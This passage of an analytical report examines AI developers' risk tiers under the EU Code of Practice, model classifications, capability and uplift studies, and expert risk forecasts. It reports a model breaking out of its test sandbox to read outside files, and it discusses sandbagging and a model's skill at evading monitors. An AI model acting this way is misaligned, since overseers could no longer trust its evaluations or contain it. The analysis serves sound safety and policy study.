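Terms such as "severe" and "catastrophic" also need defined thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The American state laws set a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore conclude that a model's potential harm is not severe under the company's own definition and still have to treat the risk as catastrophic under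 state law.

### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, based largely on a comparison with the earlier Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

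This argument depends on the earlier decision being right. In June, Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 was much less clear than for previous models, and that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, but thought the testing might be too shallow for stronger models. If each new model only has to resemble the last, models could gradually approach the threshold and cross it long before anyone notices.

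Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research. It said the model was far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR (2026) tested these abilities before release but said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In cybersecurity, Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic kept its misalignment risk estimate at "low".

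The classification didn't prevent a general release, but it affected what users could do. Anthropic applied the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's post on these safeguards, Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the less capable Opus 5. Biologists can apply to a verification programme if the safeguards on Opus 5.5 hinder their research (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). The model reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8.

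Anthropic also chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks. Here, a wider margin means setting the filters to block more borderline requests, which also blocks more harmless ones. This serves one purpose of the Code's margin, allowing for safeguards that fail, but it doesn't address the possibility that the model belongs in a higher tier.

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical for cyber offence

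In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

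OpenAI first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026, when it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex at launch as a precaution. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level.

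The pause fits both sets of rules. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be in place before deployment for a High model, and during development for a Critical one. Measure 4.2 of the Code also applies to development. The pause came while the answer was still uncertain, which is when a safety margin is meant to trigger action.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the classification. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes access starting with a limited set of organisations and extending within days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI therefore requires strict controls for a Critical model, but will sell one if it considers those controls sufficient.

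This is a problem under Measure 4.1 because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so with Astra the company has no cyber tier left that its model has not reached. If OpenAI relies on these same tiers to comply with the Code, it has to add a higher one. It would also have to specify what a model must be able to do before OpenAI withholds it from the public altogether, which the old scale does not establish.

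Anthropic's second cyber tier is similar to OpenAI's Critical tier. thezvi quotes it as the ability to "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". A model that finds unknown flaws in many critical systems but invents no new kinds of attack could be Critical at OpenAI and below Tier 2 at Anthropic. We therefore can't conclude from the two companies' labels alone that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.2.

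### Who draws the lines

A developer writes its own tiers, decides which tier its model has reached, and can revise the tiers later. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' policies and found every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is easier to measure, but it describes an outcome, so a tester still has to judge whether a given model could cause it.

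The more serious concern is that a company could reword a tier between one model and the next, which would limit the benefit CSET saw in setting tiers in advance. The contents page of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions from September 2023 to February 2026, ending with version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company can change the policy at any time, so it rests mainly on trust.

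By version 3.3, Anthropic had reworded CB-2 in what it calls a clarification. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the two wordings in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier one focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The later one requires that the model be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

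Replacing an expert seems to be a higher bar than assisting one. The difference could matter for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the earlier line, because CB-2 also concerns novel weapons, and significant help with a known weapon wouldn't be enough. Anthropic may also have meant replacement all along, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the new wording, which Anthropic wrote and benefits from, clarifies the threshold or loosens it.

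Defenders of the Code can reply that signatories have to justify their tiers to the AI Office. Signatories must explain in the Framework why the tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and include a changelog with reasons in every update. They must send each version, unredacted, to the AI Office within five business days of its approval. When a model goes on the market, its Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail.

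The Code now requires a changelog, which is a good answer to the concern that providers could quietly revise their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had argued that without changelogs, outsiders cannot tell legitimate changes from weaker commitments. The public benefits less, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

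The reply is weaker against tiers that were lenient from the start. The Code sets no maximum for acceptable risk, so the AI Office has no fixed figure it can use to show that a tier is too high. Providers also don't need the Office's approval before release. The duty to justify may produce only paperwork, depending on how closely the Office reads the reports and how willing it is to object. Requiring providers to state their margins as numbers would help, because the Office could then see whether a provider had chosen the margin that kept its model just below the threshold.

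### Categories with weak tiers

The tiers are most developed for biology, chemistry and cyber offence. The "CBRN" tiers mostly cover only chemical and biological risks. CB-1 and CB-2 leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical levels do too, because its April 2025 framework listed those risks only as an area for research.

Tiers for loss of control vary between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which is one route to losing control. Google DeepMind has experimental levels for a model's ability to undermine human oversight by reasoning about its situation. Anthropic handles misalignment mainly through an overall risk estimate, such as "low", supported by a written argument. The Code requires measurable tiers, though an overall estimate may be reasonable for a risk that depends on a model's tendencies as well as its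 capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the planned safeguards in this category especially underdeveloped, with companies mostly describing open research questions.

Harmful manipulation has the weakest tiers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and left the problem mainly to its usage policies. Google DeepMind has a single, exploratory level for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic has a separate document for legal requirements, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its summary of the risks left out manipulation when it announced the framework in December 2025, but Anthropic now states on its voluntary commitments page that the framework's tiers cover manipulation as well as CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control.

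A test result is hard to use if it isn't tied to a risk tier. For example, Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The system card's executive summary reports this comparison but doesn't connect it to any tier, so a reader can't tell how close the model is to a level that would require stronger safeguards.

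Signatories can't use other criteria in place of tiers for manipulation, because it is one of the four specified risks. Writing such tiers is at least possible, since METR (2025) included all four specified risks in its template for a company framework, though it doesn't claim that the template would reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

The harm depends heavily on the size of the audience. A moderately persuasive model that reaches 100 million voters may do more damage than an extremely persuasive one with a thousand users, but a tier based on persuasion scores alone would rank the second model higher. Measure 4.1 allows a provider to add "other suitable metrics", and the number of people a model reaches would be an obvious first choice.

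## What capability tests and uplift studies show

A provider needs evidence of what a model can do before placing it in a tier. Measure 3.2 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of how to get that evidence, including question sets, task-based tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies. The provider chooses the methods, but they must suit the model and the risk. Some testing must also be open-ended, so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour. The methods measure different things, so the same model can look dangerous on one and fairly harmless on another.

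### Four ways to test a model

Developers have used all of these methods in biology. *Section 2*, an online digest of part of the system card for Anthropic's early-2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a good selection of results.

Question sets are the cheapest method. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, compared with 0.483 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.221 for human experts. This is good evidence that the model has specialist knowledge, but weaker evidence that a beginner could use that knowledge, because the people who write such questions already know what to ask. Low scores can be more informative, because a model that can't answer the questions even with careful prompting probably can't help anyone do the work.

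In task-based tests, the model produces work that evaluators can check. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on long virology tasks, both above the benchmark of 0.80. In another test, it could design DNA sequences that assembled properly or sequences that evaded DNA manufacturers' safety screening, but it could not reliably design sequences that did both. Unlike a score alone, a result like this shows which step the model still fails at. These tests cover only work done on a computer.

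In expert probing, specialists question the model freely or judge what people produce with it. They can follow up on worrying answers and notice dangers that test designers didn't anticipate. But the results depend on their judgement, and an expert may unconsciously correct errors that a beginner couldn't. In a trial of catastrophic biological scenarios with Mythos Preview, reviewers found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed.

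Controlled trials are the only method that measures uplift directly, because they compare people who have the model with people who have only their usual tools. They are also slow and expensive. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one trial across seven developers, and it was Anthropic's. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Such a trial can show that a model improves people's plans, but not that anyone could carry them out, and with groups this small it will detect only large effects.

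### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3.1 requires three qualities in the evaluations that support a full risk assessment. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains them:

- **Internal validity:** the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. A provider can show this with large enough samples, measurements of statistical power, repeated runs, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data.
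- **External validity:** the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can document how the test differs from real conditions.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can support this through peer review or by giving the AI Office its test materials.

Internal and external validity often conflict. A multiple-choice test is easy to repeat many times under identical conditions, but it doesn't resemble anything an attacker would do. A laboratory trial is much closer to an attacker's work, but participants drop out and learn at different speeds, and reproducing the trial means recruiting new participants. Appendix 3.4 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and a realistic trial can easily take twice as long.

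Appendix 3.2 requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, both to avoid missing part of a model's ability and to keep the model from deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The Code's examples of these techniques include more computing time per answer, better tools, extra training and better prompts.

At a minimum, elicitation must match the abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the setting in which people will use the model. If the provider's scenario involves a well-funded weapons programme, testers may have to retrain the model, because such a programme could do the same with stolen weights. The wording doesn't seem to allow a weak test for a scenario involving a lone beginner, even if beginners write poor prompts. Matching the misuse actor is only a minimum, and the provider must also use state-of-the-art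 techniques.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers had reported. It records the use of "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would solve about 67% of tasks under pass@5, if the attempts were independent. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, while a beginner who can't tell good advice from bad would have a success rate closer to 20%.

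Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Anthropic found none when monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1, but the company also described the model as among its most capable at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so the lack of observed sandbagging is somewhat less reassuring.

### A trial in a real laboratory

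Very little public evidence came from physical laboratories until 2026. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gave beginners either internet access alone or internet access and OpenAI's o1, but it was too small to produce statistically significant results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was one that scientists commonly use as a research tool. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

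The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Before the assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models.

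Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is too small to mean anything, since one more success in the language-model group would have made the rates almost equal.

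| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture (everyone) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture (regular attenders) | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the result for regular attenders is statistically significant, and it deserves some caution because people may have dropped out for reasons related to their group. Participants with language models also completed cell culture about six days earlier. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

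Because few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that people with language models would succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task of this kind as people without them. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a moderate hindrance to a large help. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

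The participants' habits may explain why the effect was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. In the language-model group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The models were useful for step-by-step instructions but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind assessment also make it hard to see how a funder could have biased the result.

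### Why this doesn't settle the tier of a 2026 model

The result doesn't rule out uplift from language models, even in 2025. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

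The models have also improved since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. For example, mid-2025 models recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. A popular explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn only by practice, such as keeping cells free of contamination. If that were the only obstacle, better advice would make little difference, but these errors suggest that incorrect advice was also an obstacle.

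This seems the strongest reason not to apply the result to newer models, because a better model removes the obstacle of bad advice. Beginners with a 2026 model might still fail, since the analysis measured the accuracy of advice and they would have to follow it correctly in a laboratory.

Another problem is that users may not elicit everything a model can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. But the models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the best results the models could give.

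The difference between computer work and laboratory work probably explains part of the gap between Zhang's 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' 1.4. It can't explain all of it, because the studies also used different tasks and people.

The laboratory trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made their work easier, but they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, as a determined attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

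Even a precise figure would not determine a tier, because the Code doesn't quantify "significantly" lowering barriers. The judgement should depend on how many people would try and how many would succeed without the model. Raising the success rate from 50% to 70% is very different from raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000, though the ratio is the same. The trial's participants are also fairly similar to the people in Anthropic's CB-1 definition, but very unlike the well-resourced teams in CB-2.

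The trial is a good reason not to infer uplift from high benchmark scores, and its results should lower estimates of how much mid-2025 models could help beginners. But a company that used it to put a 2026 model in a low tier would be relying on evidence about different models.

### Developers' trials in 2026

Newer trials by developers show models improving, but the trials are small and done on paper, which limits what they can show. In Anthropic's virology trial (*Section 2*), participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol.

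A count of failures is more useful than a pass or fail result because it can give an early warning. Suppose failures occur independently and at random. With an average of 6.6 failures per plan, about 1 plan in 700 would have none. With an average of 4.3, about 1 in 70 would have none, and with an average of one, more than a third would. A small trial would record no successes at 6.6 and probably none at 4.3, even though the chance of success had increased tenfold.

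The figures are also noisy. People using Opus 4.6 had more failures than people using the older Opus 4.5, either because the newer model was less helpful for this task or because the groups differed by chance. If chance can explain that gap of 1.0, it may also explain part of the gap of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The figures compare models with each other, so they measure progress from one model to the next rather than uplift over the internet.

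Anthropic ran separate automated tests on Mythos 5.1 for its two thresholds. The CB-2 tests include designing RNA sequences and predicting how well variants of a viral shell will package genetic material. These specialist skills have many peaceful uses, and Anthropic uses them as a proxy for the rare expertise that CB-2 concerns. A controlled trial would be almost impossible because the threshold is about replacing world-leading experts, and there are too few of them to fill two groups. Anthropic therefore had to rely on proxies and expert opinion, and it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

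Anthropic was similarly unsure about Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but did not know how much it might speed up the work of people who already have expertise. The evidence is therefore weakest for the higher tier, where the potential harm is greatest.

The evidence is also mostly about biology. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the sections on chemical risks, radiological and nuclear risks, and biological evaluations all start on the same page. The virology tests and the uplift trial come under biology. A biological result is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone with a radiological device, because the materials, skills and obstacles are different.

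### Why cyber tiers rest on firmer ground

Testers of cyber capabilities can often watch a model carry out the harmful action. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses a simulated attack in which a model must complete a series of steps to take over a practice network. Testers can see whether the model gains control of a computer, how far it gets and which step stops it, so they don't have to estimate whether a written plan would have worked.

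Testers can't ethically ask a model or a volunteer to make a dangerous pathogen and see whether it spreads, so the evidence comes from harmless substitutes, single steps and written plans. Each of these adds an assumption about how the result relates to a real weapon.

Cyber tests are also easier to repeat. A tester can reset a practice network and run the same attack 100 times. If the model succeeds 30 times, the 95% interval for its true success rate is roughly 21% to 40%. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, needed eight weeks and 153 people to observe nine completions of their core tasks. The model also acts alone in many cyber tests, so the result doesn't depend on whether a volunteer asked the right question.

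In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, Vanschoren (2025) describes testing as fairly mature for cybersecurity but at an early stage for manipulation and loss of control. He also points to Inspect, the UK institute's framework for running evaluations, which includes cybersecurity tests and works with models from many providers. Shared software like Inspect helps with reproducibility because different testers can run the same test.

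Two of Anthropic's cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 used real software, the Firefox browser and a collection of open-source programs. Results on real software are a better guide to real-world capability than results on exercises invented for a test. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card.

Tests on a practice network can overstate a model's ability, because the network may have no staff watching for intruders and may contain weaknesses that its designers put there for the model to find. Tests can also understate that ability if a model fails because of a fault in the test software. Testers also have to contain the model. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but a model that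 can do this might also be able to reach the test answers.

A successful attack in a test also does not establish how much harm would follow in the world, which depends on who would use the model, what they would attack and how quickly the victims would recover. Cyber tests provide firmer evidence about a model's capability, which the Code's tiers mainly measure, but they leave much of the severity estimate uncertain.

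### Manipulation without human targets

Unlike most biological tests, tests of manipulation can easily simulate the harmful act, but they don't involve human targets. In the make-me-pay benchmark, which Vanschoren cites as an example, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. A model that succeeds at this may be no better than others at persuading voters.

A version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without safeguards planned and ran a simulated influence campaign, and scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning scores were too close to the top to tell strong models apart.

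Both objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the model is below Tier 2. The Code's safety margin has to cover errors in the assessment, so when a score in the dangerous range is inconclusive, it seems better to treat the model as Tier 2 than to exclude it from that tier. A trial with human participants could reduce the uncertainty.

### What public benchmarks leave out

The most widely used public tests cover very little of what the Code lists. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the Code's Appendix 1.3. They selected five of the benchmarks after reviewing documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They checked a language model's classifications against human experts' labels for 597 questions, then used the model to classify every question.

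On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. If each question counts only once, about 7% covered everything else in the Code's lists. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, three capabilities that matter for loss of control.

The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful. One of the six benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias and supplies 30% of the questions, so discriminatory bias alone might be expected to exceed 7%. The language model may have classified many of BBQ's questions under other headings or as irrelevant. The zeros are more believable, since a multiple-choice question about general knowledge can hardly test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

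The choice of benchmarks also limits the study's conclusion. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which are somewhat relevant to cyber offence, and their six benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, social bias and truthfulness. Developers have more specialised tests for dangerous capabilities, including the virology and cyber tests above. The study therefore shows that a provider can't rely on the popular benchmarks to comply with the Code, but it doesn't show that the risks those benchmarks miss go untested.

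The gap creates a practical problem for signatories that use the shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models, which allows a provider to compare two models on lightweight benchmarks. If the benchmarks contain no questions about evading oversight, equal scores are no evidence that the new model is as safe on that risk. The Code calls for "relevant" benchmarks, but a provider might have trouble finding any for some risks.

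### Testing in two stages

Thorough testing is expensive, so Vanschoren proposes doing it in two stages, which he calls tiers. These are different from the risk tiers in a company's Framework.

1. Every general-purpose model takes a set of fairly cheap capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations. A model that scores below a minimum and raises no red flags is generally exempt from further testing.
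2. A model that scores above the minimum takes more demanding tests for specific risks such as CBRN and cyber offence. So does any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever its score.

He mainly wants to help decide which models the law should classify as posing systemic risk. He would count harmful tendencies as well as general capability, because a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Like the proposal to count users, this would conflict with the Act's requirement that systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The second stage could cover a specialised model like ESM3 if it first qualified as general-purpose and regulators counted its field as high-risk.

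The Code has a similar division for models already in the class. Under Measure 1.2, providers run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. Worrying results can lead to a deeper assessment, but no result can exempt a model from the full process before release.

Vanschoren's proposal seems sensible for clearly weak models, where it would save the most money. He recommends that an expert group set the minimum score. He also suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months, as proposed for capability benchmarks, because fixed tests go out of date. He considers red-teaming indispensable, since capable adversaries may get around a fixed test.

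The first stage is the weak point because it relies on quick tests for manipulation and loss of control to decide which models don't need closer examination. He considers testing least developed in these two areas. Until those tests improve, a low score should probably not exempt a model that many people will use or that can act with little supervision.

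## How experts, risk models and incidents inform severity estimates

Capability tests can show that an AI model helps people make a weapon or break into a network, but not how many people would be harmed. To estimate that, a provider can ask experts, build a risk model of how the harm would happen, or look at past incidents.

### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

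For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Level 3 meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies take no additional measures. It also shows the chance of catastrophe from each risk with and without additional cost-effective measures.

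| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, cost-effective measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order by average severity means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the five risks. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their 95% intervals overlap (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics). The order also depends on the scenario. With cost-effective measures, competitive dynamics ranks well below the top risks, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) are level with them.

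This ranking groups CBRN with malware, autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives under "weapons and cyberattacks", and CBRN also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities". The study therefore supports placing weapons misuse near the top, but it can't show whether CBRN is worse than cyber offence. The estimated chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment, the closest match to the Code's loss of control, was about 17% without new measures.

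The experts also showed little agreement about priorities. When Saeri and colleagues let each expert choose three top concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

For judging severity, the chance of catastrophe is a more useful column than the average. Each level on the scale covers far more harm than the one below it, but the average treats the steps as equal. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and an 80% chance of minor harm (level 2), for an average of 2.6. Another risk is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3), so its average is 3 and it ranks higher. Yet the lower-ranked risk has an expected toll of at least 200,000 deaths, while the higher-ranked one causes fewer than 100 casualties.

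However, those estimates look high. Eighteen of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10% without new measures. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined risk.

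In May and June 2026, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. If such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters put the chance of it happening by 2031 at 25%. For experts, this implies a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (62% × 25%).

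This is lower than the 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although the Delphi study's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi study also differed by including intangible harms and harm that builds up over several years, and by reporting averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no track record as forecasters and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned. Their results seem better suited to comparing risks than to supplying probabilities for a provider's estimate.

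The panel's members most often expected a major event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation by humans ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. CBRN can still rank high on severity, because an event that kills 50 people is far more common than a pandemic. However, infrastructure errors, one of the leading expected causes, are not among the Code's four specified risks.

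### How good are the experts on biology?

Within CBRN, biological weapons have the most forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year, and more if the epidemic were larger.

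The specialists did not expect models to match such a team until after 2030. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), testing then showed that the models already had. It concludes that experts consistently underestimate AI progress in their own fields.

In a later exercise, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how many beginners would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners with only the internet would complete the core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%.

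Experts thus underestimated the models' test scores and overestimated how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory. The overestimate matters more for severity, because no one is harmed until someone turns the advice into a working weapon.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median to 0.2% and their answers moved closer together. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

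They thought laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles. If a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk.

### From a pathway to a number

Measure 3.3 of the Code requires providers to model each systemic risk, building on the scenarios they wrote under Measure 2.2. The Code defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise (quoted in Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). Chin's own pathways don't include numbers, which are optional.

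Chin divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In his biological scenario, a malicious actor uses an AI design tool to help design, produce and release a pathogen. The developer can intervene early by limiting what the tool does, and health authorities can intervene late by containing the outbreak. The severity of an attack therefore depends partly on hospitals, vaccines and public health measures, which tests of the model cannot assess.

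He also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
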